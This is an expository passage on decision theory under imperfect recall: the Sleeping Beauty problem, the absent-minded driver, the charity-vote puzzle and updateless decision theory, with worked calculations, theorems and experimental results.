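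Conitzer calls a game additive if each choice adds the same amount to the total whatever Beauty does at other wakings, and does not affect how often she wakes or what she knows when she wakes. The ticket and the Dutch books are additive. He proves that in every additive game a thirder who follows CDT gets the highest ex ante value, and that a halfer who follows CDT sometimes does not. A more general theorem covers games in which choices interact, but it guarantees only that the best policy is among those a thirder who follows CDT can accept.

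Conitzer considers the question open even for additive games, since a halfer may say that once she is awake she should go by her present beliefs rather than by what looked best on Sunday. He considers a Beauty whose bets would reveal her beliefs more clearly, because she cares only about the next few minutes and receives her winnings at once in chocolate. EDT gives her no reason to count what she wins at the other waking, since she doesn't care about it. Whichever decision theory she follows, she will pay up to 2/3 of the prize for a chance of chocolate on tails if she is a thirder, and up to 1/2 if she is a halfer. But she doesn't care about her total winnings over the experiment either, so nobody can use that total to show her that she has paid the wrong price.

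## The absent-minded driver: one plan carried out at two indistinguishable points

In the Sleeping Beauty problem, a coin toss determines how often Beauty wakes, whatever she does. The absent-minded driver, without knowing it, determines by his own choice whether he will have to choose again. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) introduced the case.

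A man in a bar is planning his drive home. The highway has two exits that look the same to him, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other. The first exit leads to a dangerous area, which is worth 0 to him. The second leads home, which is worth 4. If he drives past both, he can't turn back and has to spend the night in a motel, which is worth 1. He knows all this, and he can't leave himself a note.

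The two exits form a single *information set*, a group of decision points that the agent cannot tell apart. The driver may reach this set twice on one trip without knowing it, which Piccione and Rubinstein call *absentmindedness*. In ordinary forgetting, a person can still know which decision she faces. Someone who can't remember which drawer she put her keys in knows that she is now looking for them and not putting them away.

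### The plan he makes in the bar

If the driver has to settle on one action for every exit, he can't get home. Always leaving is worth 0 and always continuing is worth 1. But if he tosses a coin at each exit, he gets home a quarter of the time, and his average rises to 1.25. In general, if he continues with probability p at each exit, the ex ante value of his policy is

V(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

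The slope of this curve, 4 − 6p, is zero at p = 2/3, where the value is 4/3. His best policy is therefore to continue with probability 2/3.

Randomising helps him only because he draws afresh at each exit, so he may act differently at each. Tossing a coin once in the bar to choose between "always leave" and "always continue" would only average their payoffs, 0 and 1. John Isbell showed in 1957 that an agent without absentmindedness never needs to randomise, because some fixed choice at each information set does at least as well.

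### Second thoughts on the road

The driver sets off with this plan and comes to an exit. He was sure to reach the first exit and had a probability of 2/3 of reaching the second. Over many trips he would see the first exit three times for every two times he saw the second, so he counts as a thirder does and gives probability 3/5 to being at the first.

Suppose he now reconsiders the whole plan, asking with what probability p he should continue from here on. If he is at the first exit, his prospects are the same as they were in the bar, 4p − 3p². If he is at the second, they are 4(1 − p) + p, or 4 − 3p. Together these give

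3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p) = 1.6 + 1.2p − 1.8p²,

which is highest at p = 1/3. By this reckoning, keeping to the plan is worth 1.6 and switching to 1/3 is worth 1.8. He wants the same things as before, and he always knew that he would reach an exit, yet he now seems to have a reason to change his mind.

Changing the plan would be a mistake. If he reasons this way at every exit, he continues with probability 1/3, and his average payoff is 1 instead of 4/3. He would also want to revise the new plan. If he expects to continue with probability 1/3, he should assign probability 3/4 to being at the first exit, and the same calculation then gives 1/2 as the best probability of continuing. The only policy he would not want to revise in this way is to continue with probability 4/9, which has an average payoff of about 1.19.

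### Changing only the present action

Piccione and Rubinstein called this a paradox. Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, replied that the driver does consider different things in the bar and at an exit, but that this is not an inconsistency. They observe that at either exit he can decide only what he does there, and that he knows he will reason the same way at the other.

The driver who calculated 1/3 made two mistakes. He assumed that if he was at the first exit, he could decide what he would do at both. He also assumed that if he was at the second, he had followed the old plan at the first, although he would have reconsidered it there in the same way.

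He should instead treat his behaviour at the other exit as fixed and vary only what he does now. If he continues with probability 2/3 at the other exit, the two actions are worth

leave: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6

continue: 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6.

They are equally good, so he has no reason to depart from his plan. If he expects to continue with some other probability q, continuing now is better than leaving by

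(4 − 6q) / (1 + q),

which is positive when q is below 2/3 and negative when it is above. The best policy is therefore the only ratifiable one here.

It may still seem odd that the trip is worth 1.6 to him at an exit when it was worth 4/3 in the bar. Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern pointed out that he would accept 4/3 in the bar to give up the trip, but refuse the same offer as soon as he reached an exit. *The Forgetful Passenger*, a companion note by Aumann, Hart and Perry, has an example that helps explain this. A passenger leaves the road at each of two junctions with probability 1/2. A lottery ticket costs $30 and pays $100 if he ends up beyond both. A single ticket bought at the start is a bad deal because it wins only a quarter of the time. But suppose he buys a ticket at every junction he reaches. Half the time he loses $30, a quarter of the time he loses $60, and a quarter of the time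 he wins $200 after spending $60. He gains $5 on average because he holds two tickets whenever he wins.

In the same way, 4/3 is the driver's average over trips and 1.6 is his average over visits to an exit. The worst trips, which end in the dangerous area, count for less in the second average because they include only one visit. *Remarks on the absentminded driver* (2003) also accepts that the driver's valuation changes, but argues that he only appears to be in danger of abandoning the plan.

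### How much does he control?

In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) did not dispute the arithmetic, but they objected to the claim that the only correct way for the driver to reason is to treat himself at the other exit as a twin whose behaviour is fixed. Their original paper had already described this reasoning and proved that it always permits the best policy. Aumann and colleagues had said that only some "mysterious psychic process" could let the driver control the other exit from the one where he is. Piccione and Rubinstein asked what equally mysterious process could convince him that changing his mind now is no evidence of what he will do later in identical circumstances.

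They also think that the paradox is strongest when the driver cannot randomise. His best plan is then always to continue. But when he reaches an exit, he gives each position a probability of 1/2, so leaving now is worth 2 and continuing is worth 1, even if he treats his choice at the other exit as fixed. Always leaving is no more stable, because he would then know that he was at the first exit and could get home by continuing this once. Aumann and colleagues did not find this case particularly interesting. Piccione and Rubinstein answered that rational choice is always choice from given options, which need not include a randomising device. They are right that the reply from Aumann and colleagues works only if the driver can randomise.

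Other contributors to the same journal issue proposed different limits on what the driver controls. Itzhak Gilboa replaced him with two agents who are equally likely to go first, each of whom takes the other's behaviour as given. If both behave alike, they continue with probability 2/3. Another possibility is that one always leaves and the other always continues, which is worth 2 on average because the one who leaves is at the second exit half the time. A single driver can't use this arrangement because he doesn't know which agent he is.

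In Battigalli (1997), an agent who reconsiders her plan can change her present action, but she can change later actions only at points that the old plan would never have reached. On this view, she can't give new instructions to a later self who has no sign that anything has changed. Piccione and Rubinstein replied that an officer who can see the enemy may be unable to describe its position to the gunners but still able to tell them whether to fire. Likewise, a person may remember her decision after forgetting what she learned.

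They also described a driver who can bind his later self. A program chooses his action at each exit, continuing with probability 2/3. Each time, he can type Y to accept this, or N to replace the program for the rest of the trip with one that continues with some other probability, say 1/3. If he believes that he typed Y at any earlier exit, typing N now is worth 1.8 and typing Y is worth 1.6. Piccione and Rubinstein present this as another variant of the paradox, but the keyboard gives him an option he did not have before. If he types N with probability n whenever the program asks, the ex ante value is

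4/3 + n/3 − 2n²/3,

which rises to 1.375 at n = 1/4. So it would have been sensible, even in the bar, to plan to type N occasionally. When the story gives him real control over the later exit, the best plan changes too, and his wish to type N no longer conflicts with it.

### A different answer: 0.53

Milano and Perea (2023), in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, question the assumption that the driver learns nothing when he sees an exit. They offer two models. In one, he is unsure beforehand which exits he will fail to notice, and he drives past any he misses regardless of his plan. Planning to leave then pays 4 if he misses only the first exit, 1 if he misses both and 0 otherwise, while planning to continue always pays 1. Noticing an exit rules out his having missed both, but the two plans pay the same in that case, so he keeps his original preference. This model removes the inconsistency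 by assuming a driver who overlooks exits, whereas the original driver sees them but can't tell them apart.

Their other model keeps the original story and uses centred worlds. There are two times and three possible trips, which makes six centres. When he sees an exit, he rules out one of them, the later time on the trip where he has already turned off into the dangerous area. If each time on a given trip is equally likely, the expected payoff of continuing with probability p is then

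2 × (4p − 3p²) / (1 + p),

which is highest at about p = 0.53. Milano and Perea argue that this is the only choice that protects him from a sure loss through a series of bets.

But the ex ante value of this policy is only about 1.28. The driver has made the same mistake as the evidential thirder who paid too much for Beauty's ticket. He gives double weight to trips with two exits and also rates each policy by what it does at both exits. Since the bad trips have only one exit, leaving looks safer than it is. It is hard to see why he should accept a worse average on every series of trips to protect himself from bets that nobody in the story offers.

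### Drivers in the laboratory

Huck and Müller (2000), in *Absent-minded drivers in the lab*, argue that the standard methods of experimental economics cannot make people absent-minded. They therefore tested Gilboa's version, with a different person at each exit. When they repeatedly re-paired people at random, they found strong support for the equilibrium that matches the best plan made in the bar. When the same partners played repeatedly, they learned to divide the roles, with one leaving and the other continuing. These results are about coordination between two people, neither of whom had made a plan that they could later be tempted to abandon.

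Deck and Sarangi (2006), in *Inducing Absent-Mindedness in the Lab*, tried to make people absent-minded by overloading them. Participants saw a long series of road maps, each twice, and had five seconds for each choice while also doing a matching task. They left more often than they would have under the best policy, which is the direction Piccione and Rubinstein's calculation predicts. The comparison with their plans was less clear, because when planning they had to name one action for both exits, while on the road they could act differently at each.

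A later experiment gave participants the same means of randomising in both stages and removed the time limit. They filled an imaginary urn with 100 balls marked "exit" or "continue", and the computer drew one to decide the move. In the planning stage they filled one urn for each of 56 maps, which combined 14 sets of payoffs with four background colours. In the action stage they met those maps and 16 extra ones twice each, making 144 decisions. Each urn they filled in this stage applied to only one of the exits.

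Participants left the road more often in the action stage than they had planned to, in all four versions of the experiment and with ten sets of payoffs. Because the second showing of a map comes later, this difference could have arisen if participants continued more in the early rounds and left more in the late ones. To rule this out, two versions assigned the two urns to the exits at random, and the difference remained. People do seem to feel the pull that Piccione and Rubinstein described, but we can't tell from their choices whether they used the same calculation.

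### Why the best policy is always ratifiable

The driver's indifference at 2/3 is an instance of a general theorem. The numerator of (4 − 6q)/(1 + q) is the slope of V at q, and the denominator is the average number of exits he reaches. The same relation holds in any decision tree.

Take a policy π and an information set I. Let P(h | π) be the probability of reaching a decision point h in I, and let N be the sum of these probabilities over all the points in I, which is the average number of times the agent visits I. *Generalised thirding* gives each point the credence P(h | π)/N. For the driver, the probabilities of reaching the exits are 1 and 2/3, so N is 5/3 and the credences are 3/5 and 2/5. Under CDT, the value of taking action a now is

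C(a) = Σ P(h | π)/N · U(h, a), summed over the points h in I,

where U(h, a) is the expected utility of taking a at h and following π everywhere else. The theorem says that

∂V/∂π(a) = N · C(a).

The left side is the rate at which the ex ante value changes as the policy's probability of choosing a at I goes up.

To see why, we can add a tiny amount ε to that probability at every point in I. The probability of a complete run is the product of the probabilities of its steps. When we multiply these products out, the terms without ε add up to the old value. Each term with a single ε stands for taking the extra a at exactly one point and following π everywhere else. Together these terms equal ε times the sum of P(h | π) · U(h, a), which is ε · N · C(a). Terms with ε² or higher powers stand for two or more departures in a single run and become negligible as ε shrinks.

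Probabilities must add up to 1, so any increase for a has to come from some other action b. Moving ε from b to a changes the ex ante value by roughly

ε · N · (C(a) − C(b)).

If π is a best policy and sometimes chooses b, this can't be positive, because the change would then improve π. So no action is worth more than the ones π already uses. An agent who follows a best policy, reasons causally and has thirder credences will therefore never expect to gain by departing from the policy once.

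Piccione and Rubinstein proved that best policies are ratifiable in this sense. Jessica Taylor later proved a version for agents without memory, and Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer developed a general account that also covers EDT. The proof outlined here comes from *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023).

The theorem assumes that every decision point belongs to exactly one information set. This assumption fails if a driver recognises the first exit when he is there but cannot tell at the second which exit he is at. Board, in *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, relaxes the assumption and constructs a case in which the best plan is not ratifiable. He also shows that an agent with more information can do worse than one with less. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*,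 extend Piccione and Rubinstein's approach to games with several players and prove that every finite game has an equilibrium of this kind.

### Why bad policies can be ratifiable too

Suppose the driver now gets 1 for leaving at the first exit, 0 for leaving at the second and 2 for driving past both. The value of continuing with probability p is

V(p) = (1 − p) + 2p²,

so always continuing is worth 2 and always leaving is worth 1.

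If the driver expects always to leave, he knows that any exit he sees is the first. Leaving gives him 1. If he continues, he expects to leave at the next exit and get 0. So he leaves, even though continuing at both exits would give him 2, because under CDT he can consider changing his choice at only one exit at a time.

He may even be content with the worst possible policy. The value falls to its minimum of 0.875 at p = 1/4, where the slope is also zero, so leaving and continuing are worth the same to him, 0.8 each. A single-action test detects whether a small change in the policy would help to first order, and no small change does at the lowest point of the curve.

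This failure can also occur without absentmindedness. Suppose someone hides a key in the left or the right drawer, forgets which, and later has time to search only one. Finding it on the right is worth 2, finding it on the left is worth 1, and not finding it is worth nothing. She should hide it on the left if she expects to search there, and search on the left if she expects to have hidden it there. If she does both, she gets 1 instead of 2 because she fails to coordinate with herself, as Beauty did in Conitzer's game with three wakings.

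### The counterpart for evidential reasoners

A driver who follows evidential decision theory treats what he does now as evidence of what he does at the other exit, so he can consider changing both together. He then needs different credences, as in the Sleeping Beauty problem.

*Generalised double halving* extends the double halfers' rule to any decision tree. The agent conditionalises on passing through the information set, then divides the probability of each complete course of events equally among its visits to the set. Under the driver's best policy, the trip to the dangerous area has probability 1/3, the trip home 2/9 and the trip to the motel 4/9. He is sure to see an exit, so conditionalising leaves these probabilities unchanged. The trips home and to the motel each reach both exits, so their probabilities are divided equally between the two. The first exit therefore has probability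 1/3 + 1/9 + 2/9 = 2/3, compared with 3/5 under generalised thirding.

With these credences, a causal driver would depart from the best policy, because continuing is worth 5/3 to him and leaving only 4/3, whereas an evidential driver would keep to it. The agent's choice in an information set does not affect the probability of reaching the set for the first time, or the courses of events that avoid it. So if he maximises his expected utility given that he is in the set, he also maximises the ex ante value over everything he might do there. A best policy always meets this standard, and if there is only one information set, only a best policy does. With payoffs of 1, 0 and 2, the evidential halfer therefore always continues.

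For the original driver, the four combinations of credence and decision theory give these probabilities of continuing, with ex ante values in brackets.

| | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Generalised thirding | 2/3 (1.33) | 0.53 (1.28) |
| Generalised double halving | 0.74 (1.32) | 2/3 (1.33) |

The pattern is the same as for Beauty's ticket, where the causal thirder and the evidential halfer also got the best result. Milano and Perea's answer is in the top right corner.

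Evidential reasoners can also fail to coordinate when there are several information sets. In an example from Tewolde and colleagues, an agent chooses L, C or R. If she chooses L, she faces the same choice again without knowing that it is a repeat, and later she may have to choose X or Y. She gets 5 for choosing L, then R, then X. She gets 1 for choosing R straight away and then Y, and nothing otherwise. The policy "R, then Y" gives her 1, and she keeps to it because changing what she does at either information set alone doesn't help her. If she chose L and R with equal probability and then chose X, she would get 5/4 on average.

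Tewolde and colleagues define EDT more narrowly than Conitzer's Dutch book does. Their agent treats her choice as evidence only about her choices at points she can't tell apart, whereas Conitzer's Beauty treated her choice in a white room as evidence about her choice in a black one. On the narrower definition, every best policy is ratifiable for an evidential halfer, and every policy ratifiable for an evidential halfer is also ratifiable for a causal thirder. Neither statement holds in reverse. In the same example, the policy "C, then X" is worth nothing, but a causal thirder accepts it because no single departure from it gives her both an L and an R.

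### Finding the best policy

If checking single actions isn't enough, the agent has to compare whole policies, which can be very hard. The ex ante value is a polynomial in the probabilities that make up the policy, as 4p − 3p² is for the driver, and any polynomial in such probabilities is the ex ante value of some decision problem with imperfect recall. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the construction with 2x²y − 3xyz. A fair coin selects one of the two terms. For 2x²y, the agent gets 4 if she says yes at two points of type x and one of type y. For −3xyz, she gets −6 if she says yes at one point of each type x, y and z. Any no gives her 0. If x, y and z are her probabilities of saying yes at each type of point, her average payoff is the polynomial.

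An agent who forgets nothing can find her best policy in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the tree. With imperfect recall, even deciding whether any policy reaches a given value is NP-hard, which means that a fast general method would also solve many famous search problems for which no fast method is known. Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo gave an early proof of this kind in 1992.

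Logic puzzles show why. In one, a condition is picked at random from a list. Each condition, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", requires at least one of its three statements to be true. The agent is asked whether A, B and C are true, one at a time. She forgets the earlier questions and doesn't know which condition was picked, so she has to treat A the same way wherever it comes up. She gets a payoff of 1 if her answers meet the condition. She can be certain of that payoff only if some assignment of true and false satisfies the whole list, and deciding whether such an assignment exists is a standard NP-hard problem.

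Tewolde and colleagues show that the difficulty remains with a single information set. Under standard assumptions about complexity, it is also hard to find a policy that is even approximately ratifiable for an evidential halfer. Policies that are ratifiable for a causal thirder are easier to find. No small change to such a policy improves its value to first order, so an agent can look for one by repeatedly adjusting her probabilities in the direction of steepest improvement. This method is efficient at moderate precision, though probably not at very high precision. Tewolde and colleagues ask whether this difference in difficulty counts in favour of CDT, at least for some purposes. It may for an agent with little time to calculate, but the policy she finds may be a poor one.

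The 2026 study measured how poorly these policies perform in practice on 61 problems of three types. In some, an agent faces tests that it cannot distinguish from real use. In others, it searches a network for suitable candidates and forgets the unsuitable ones it has examined, as in a game of Battleship without a record of misses. The rest are random trees. The largest problems have over 20 million points.

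The researchers compared eight methods. Gurobi, a commercial program, searches for the best policy and is guaranteed to have found it if the search finishes. The other seven search only for policies that are ratifiable for a causal thirder. Three of them are forms of gradient descent, which follows the slope in small steps, and four are forms of regret matching, which makes an action more likely the more the agent would have gained by choosing it in earlier rounds.

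| Method | Converged | Reached the best value found |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| Gradient descent | 72.1% | 44.3% |
| Optimistic gradient descent | 72.1% | 44.3% |
| AMSGrad | 98.4% | 60.7% |
| Regret matching (RM) | 83.6% | 70.5% |
| RM+ | 90.2% | 70.5% |
| Predictive RM | 78.7% | 73.8% |
| Predictive RM+ | 80.3% | 70.5% |

The time limit was four hours for most problems. "Best" in the last column is the highest value any of the eight methods found, which may be below the true maximum. Results for the seven simpler methods are medians over 12 random starting points. The researchers helped gradient descent by reporting, for each problem, the best of four step sizes for the two basic versions and the best of 27 settings for AMSGrad. Regret matching has no settings to adjust, so its lead in value is more impressive than the table suggests, and AMSGrad's lead in convergence is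 less impressive.

On the smaller problems the researchers highlight, where Gurobi finished and the best value is known, the simpler methods found it too. So a ratifiable policy is often a good one, but not always. On one random tree with about 42,000 points, Gurobi had found a policy worth 0.69 when its time ran out, and none of the other methods got beyond 0.65. Tewolde and colleagues also constructed problems in which some of the methods do as badly as possible. In one of these, the value of choosing an action with probability x is 16x²(1 − x)², which is highest at x = 1/2. Unless regret matching starts at exactly x = 1/2, its first step takes it to x = 0 or x = 1, and it stays there because the value and the slope are both zero.

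## The charity vote: when updating on a true observation makes everyone choose worse

The charity vote shows that these problems can arise without the forgetting that affects both Beauty and the absent-minded driver. Ten people who know exactly who they are each learn one true fact, and if they act on it in the obvious way, they do worse than if they had ignored it.

Ten people want to raise as much money as possible for a charity. An organiser puts them in separate rooms and tosses a fair coin. On heads he picks one of them at random as a "decider", and on tails he picks nine. He tells each person whether she is a decider, but not how many other deciders there are, and then asks every decider to say "yea" or "nay". The post *Solve Psy-Kosh's non-anthropic problem* states the puzzle in this form, with the following donations.

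| | Heads (one decider) | Tails (nine deciders) |
|---|---|---|
| All deciders say yea | $100 | $1,000 |
| All deciders say nay | $700 | $700 |
| Deciders disagree | cannot happen | nothing |

If the ten can meet beforehand, they agree on nay, which is worth $700 for certain. Agreeing on yea is worth 1/2 × 100 + 1/2 × 1,000 = $550 on average.

One of them, Ann, then goes to her room and learns that she is a decider. She had a 9 in 10 chance of hearing this on tails and a 1 in 10 chance on heads, so by Bayes' theorem

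P(tails | Ann is a decider) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

Yea now seems to be worth 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 100 = $910, against $700 for nay. But every decider can do the same calculation, and if they all act on it, the charity gets $550 on average instead of $700. The post's question is which answer is right, and anyone who defends the original plan must also find the error in Ann's calculation.

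### Ordinary evidence

Ann's 0.9 is hard to fault. She learned something when she became a decider, because she might not have become one. Beauty was sure to wake, so a halfer could say that she learns nothing by waking. If the organiser had told Ann that she wasn't a decider, she would have given tails a probability of 0.1, and over many rounds both figures would match the frequencies she sees.

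One commenter on the post describes a case where the same evidence is worth money. An outsider decides for everybody and may first open one door at random. If she finds a decider, she should say yea, which is then worth $910 on average. If she finds somebody else, she should say nay and take the $700. Each happens half the time, so she averages $805, $105 more than she could get without looking. But if a host who knows the roles always shows her a decider, she learns nothing about the coin and should say nay.

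Ann's room is like the randomly opened door, because she might have found that she was not a decider. The organiser is more like the host, because whoever he asks for a vote is a decider however the coin landed.

### Copies in coloured rooms

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the discussion forum LessWrong, posed the original version of the puzzle in 2009. He imagined twenty copies of one person waking up in separate rooms. A "logical coin", the 256th binary digit of pi, determines the room colours, and none of the copies knows the digit. If it is 1, eighteen copies wake in green rooms and two in red. If it is 0, the numbers are reversed. Yudkowsky asks every copy in a green room whether he should give $1 to each copy in a green room and take $3 from each copy in a red one, and he does so only if they all say yes.

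A copy who wakes in a green room gives the digit 1 a probability of 0.9. If she cares equally about all the copies, she values a yes at

0.9 × (18 × 1 − 2 × 3) + 0.1 × (2 × 1 − 18 × 3) = +$5.60.

Before the experiment, with both digits equally likely, the policy of saying yes in green rooms is worth

0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × (−52) = −$20.

Yudkowsky first suspected that the trouble came from caring about one's copies, so he replaced the money with paperclips, which the agent values wherever they are. A unanimous yes makes one paperclip if the digit is 1 and destroys three if it is 0. An agent who sees a green room expects a unanimous yes to gain 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 paperclips, but before seeing the room it expects a loss of one. He concluded that an agent would not want its future versions to update on anthropic evidence. This worried him because he thought it might leave him unable to deny that he was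 a Boltzmann brain, a mind formed by chance from random particles, with false memories of a past.

The commenter Psy-Kosh replied in *Actually... how is this an anthropic situation AT ALL?* that the problem didn't need copies. Twenty people could discuss it first, then each draw a marble without replacement from a bucket holding either eighteen green and two red or the reverse. Those who draw green vote. The probabilities and payoffs are the same as with the rooms. Psy-Kosh pointed out that if Yudkowsky's argument counted against updating on anthropic evidence, it also counted against Bayesian updating in general. Yudkowsky accepted that the two problems were equivalent and that anyone holding a green marble should give the mostly green bucket a probability of 0.9. The charity vote is a later version with simpler payoffs.

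The thread *Actually… how is this an anthropic situation AT ALL?* includes an even smaller version. Two people each draw one of two marbles. One marble is green, and the other is green on heads and red on tails. Someone who draws green should give heads a probability of 2/3, the same probability a thirder Beauty gives tails. Psy-Kosh kept such credences and held that only the choice changes. Under odd payout rules, a person's best choice may look as if she had never updated, but the rules do not change what she should believe.

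### What the $910 leaves out

If the credence is right, the fault has to lie in what Ann does with it. To find it, we can list the possible cases. On heads any of the ten may be the only decider, and on tails any of the ten may be the only person the organiser leaves out. That makes twenty equally likely cases. If all the deciders say yea instead of nay, the charity loses $600 in each heads case and gains $300 in each tails case. Over the twenty cases the change is

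10 × 300 − 10 × 600 = −$3,000,

an average loss of $150.

Ann is a decider in nine of the tails cases and one of the heads cases. Over these ten cases, the total change is 9 × $300 − $600 = $2,100, an average gain of $210. This is the difference between her $910 and her $700, and her calculation is correct for the ten cases she considers.

But Ann has also assumed that the other deciders will vote as she does because they reason as she does. If so, somebody else also votes yea in each of the nine heads cases where that person is the only decider, and each of those votes costs the charity $600. Ann leaves these cases out because she knows that she is a decider. Beauty, in Conitzer's white room, left out the black rooms in the same way.

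The two valuations are nevertheless consistent. If Ann had learned that she was not a decider, she would have valued a unanimous yea at 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 100 = $190. She is equally likely to be in either role, so her valuation before learning her role is the average of $910 and $190, which is $550. As a decider she would favor a unanimous yea. As a non-decider she would have no vote, but she would oppose a unanimous yea much more strongly than she would favor it as a decider.

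Another diagnosis is that Ann takes too much credit. On tails nine people make the same choice, and each of them counts the whole donation as the result of her own vote. Nick Bostrom suggested to Yudkowsky that an agent might divide responsibility among everyone who makes the decision. Ann would then count only a ninth of the donation on tails:

yea: 0.9 × 1,000/9 + 0.1 × 100 = 110

nay: 0.9 × 700/9 + 0.1 × 700 = 140.

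This favours nay. The same method gives −0.1 for the paperclip bet, so the copies in green rooms would refuse it. In such cases the method always agrees with the original plan, because it is the ex ante calculation in another form. For example, 110 and 140 are 550 and 700 divided by five, the average number of deciders.

The reason for dividing responsibility in this way is less clear. If the other eight deciders say yea, a single nay from Ann costs the charity all $1,000, so her vote determines the full amount rather than a ninth of it. Division would be correct in a different game, where the organiser split the money among the deciders and each cared only about her own share. Yudkowsky disliked the proposal but was not happy with the alternatives either.

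### One vote at a time

The $910 calculation treats Ann's vote as evidence about the votes of the other deciders, as an evidential decision theorist might. Under causal decision theory she holds their votes fixed and varies only her own. Suppose the coin landed tails, and let P be the probability that the other eight deciders all say yea and Q the probability that they all say nay. Ann's options are then worth

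yea: 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × P × 1,000 = 10 + 900P

nay: 0.1 × 700 + 0.9 × Q × 700 = 70 + 630Q.

If she trusts the others to keep to the agreement, P is 0 and Q is 1. Nay is then worth $700 and yea only $10, because a lone yea leaves the charity with nothing if the coin landed tails. She therefore keeps to the plan even though she believes the coin probably landed tails. A causal decision theorist can update on her role here without being tempted to break a sound agreement.

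She can also get stuck in a bad policy. If she expects the others to say yea, then yea is worth $910 and nay is worth $70. When all ten follow either unanimous policy, no one can raise more by deviating alone. The same is true when each says yea about 71 per cent of the time, which is the worst probability they could share and raises only $160 on average.

Suppose the ten have never met, and Ann is sure that the other deciders will all give the same answer but has no idea which. With P and Q both at 1/2, yea is worth $460 and nay $385, so she says yea. She would say yea whenever she put the chance that the others all say yea above about 45 per cent. Ten strangers who reason like this would all say yea and raise $550 on average. Deciders who use CDT will follow the better plan only if they already expect one another to follow it.

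### Updateless decision theory

Updateless decision theory (UDT) lets the deciders find the better plan without meeting. Wei Dai proposed it in the LessWrong post *Towards a New Decision Theory*. According to *Timeline of decision theory*, the post appeared on 13 August 2009 and did not yet use the theory's name.

Wei Dai asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm, S, which receives an input X containing all its memories and observations and must return an output Y. The world is a program that runs S at one or more points. Choosing Y settles what S returns wherever it receives X, so it affects every part of the world that depends on that output at once. If it is uncertain which program describes the world, S gives each candidate program a weight in advance, works out how each would run for every possible output, and returns the output with the highest expected utility.

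In this procedure, the agent can ignore a program if it never runs S on X and nothing in it depends on what S would return for X, since the choice makes no difference there. Every other program keeps its original weight, even if the agent's observations seem to exclude it, because the agent never sets a program's probability to zero and scales up the others.

The charity vote requires two programs, heads and tails, each with weight 1/2. Suppose for now that the input to S is "you are a decider". The heads program runs S on this input once, and the tails program runs it nine times. If S returns "yea", the heads program ends with a donation of $100 and the tails program with $1,000, for an average of $550. If S returns "nay", both end with $700. So S returns "nay". The nine runs on tails do not give that program nine times the weight, because together they produce one donation.

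In fact each decider also knows their own name, so the inputs differ. Ann receives "you are Ann and you are a decider", while Ben receives the same message with his name. Wei Dai's first version, UDT 1.0, chooses an output for Ann's input alone and has to work out what this implies for Ben's output. In 2010 Wei Dai found a case where this fails. A machine copies someone and tells one copy that she is number 1 and the other that she is number 2. Each chooses A or B, and each gets $10 if their choices differ. If copy 1 thinks her choice implies that copy 2 chooses the same letter, she expects to get nothing whichever she chooses. If she thinks it implies that copy 2 chooses the other letter, she expects $10 either way and may as well choose A. But copy 2 can reason the same way and also choose A, in which case they both get nothing.

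The corrected version, UDT 1.1, compares complete rules for turning inputs into outputs. The copies have four rules to consider, and they get their $10 if both choose "A for number 1, B for number 2". The ten voters have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rules, since each name can be paired with yea or nay. The best rule has everyone say nay and is worth $700. Having everyone say yea is worth $550, and no rule that gives different people different answers is worth more than $355. The LessWrong reference page *Updateless Decision Theory* describes the idea as choosing the best policy by one's prior beliefs and acting on it, as if one had already made every commitment one would have wanted to make.

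Despite its name, the theory doesn't require an agent to waste information. Wei Dai shows that an agent who predicts the colours of balls drawn from an urn, and wants the best average score, will give the same probabilities as someone who updates in the usual way. Under UDT, the outsider who opened a door should say yea if she finds a decider and nay if she doesn't, because that is the best policy. Ann's observation differs from the outsider's because any of nine other people might have made it, and UDT takes account of what they would then do. Armstrong's *Anthropic Decision Theory* develops a related method for anthropic problems.

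A harder case for UDT is the counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov introduced earlier in 2009. Omega, a reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for $100. On tails it pays her $10,000 if it predicts that she would have paid on heads. An agent who starts with $100 and would pay ends up with $0 or $10,100, an average of $5,050, while one who would refuse always keeps her $100. So UDT recommends paying, even though the agent knows when Omega asks for the money that the coin landed heads and that she will get nothing in return.

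In *A critique of functional decision theory*, MacAskill (2019) objects to a close relative of UDT on the grounds that someone who is certain what each of her options would bring should take the best one. The objection has force against paying Omega, but it doesn't apply to the charity vote, where no decider knows how the coin landed. If the organiser told the deciders that it had landed tails, the best policy would be to say yea on hearing this, and UDT would recommend that.

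### Does the plan bind someone who knows her role?

Wolfgang Schwarz's *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* states a principle of dynamic consistency: a plan is rationally choosable exactly when it is rationally implementable. Roughly, a plan is choosable if someone who was able to choose it in advance, and was sure to follow it, could rationally choose it. It is implementable if she could rationally carry out each step when its time came. The principle concerns one person's successive acts, but we can apply it to the ten voters. Under CDT, "everyone says nay" is both choosable and implementable, while "everyone says yea" is implementable but not choosable. For someone who follows EDT and updates on her role, "everyone says nay" is choosable but not implementable.

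Anthony DiGiovanni accepts this kind of result in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*. He writes about Beauty's bets, but his argument carries over to Ann. An agent can choose only among the options she has at the time. Before the coin toss, she may be able to make a binding commitment, and an evidential decision theorist should then commit to nay, because $700 is more than $550. If she makes no commitment and later learns that she is a decider, she can only vote. She should consider how likely heads and tails are on her evidence and what her vote indicates about the other deciders, and both considerations favour yea. Ann would have wanted to say nay before she knew her role, but she now chooses with that knowledge.

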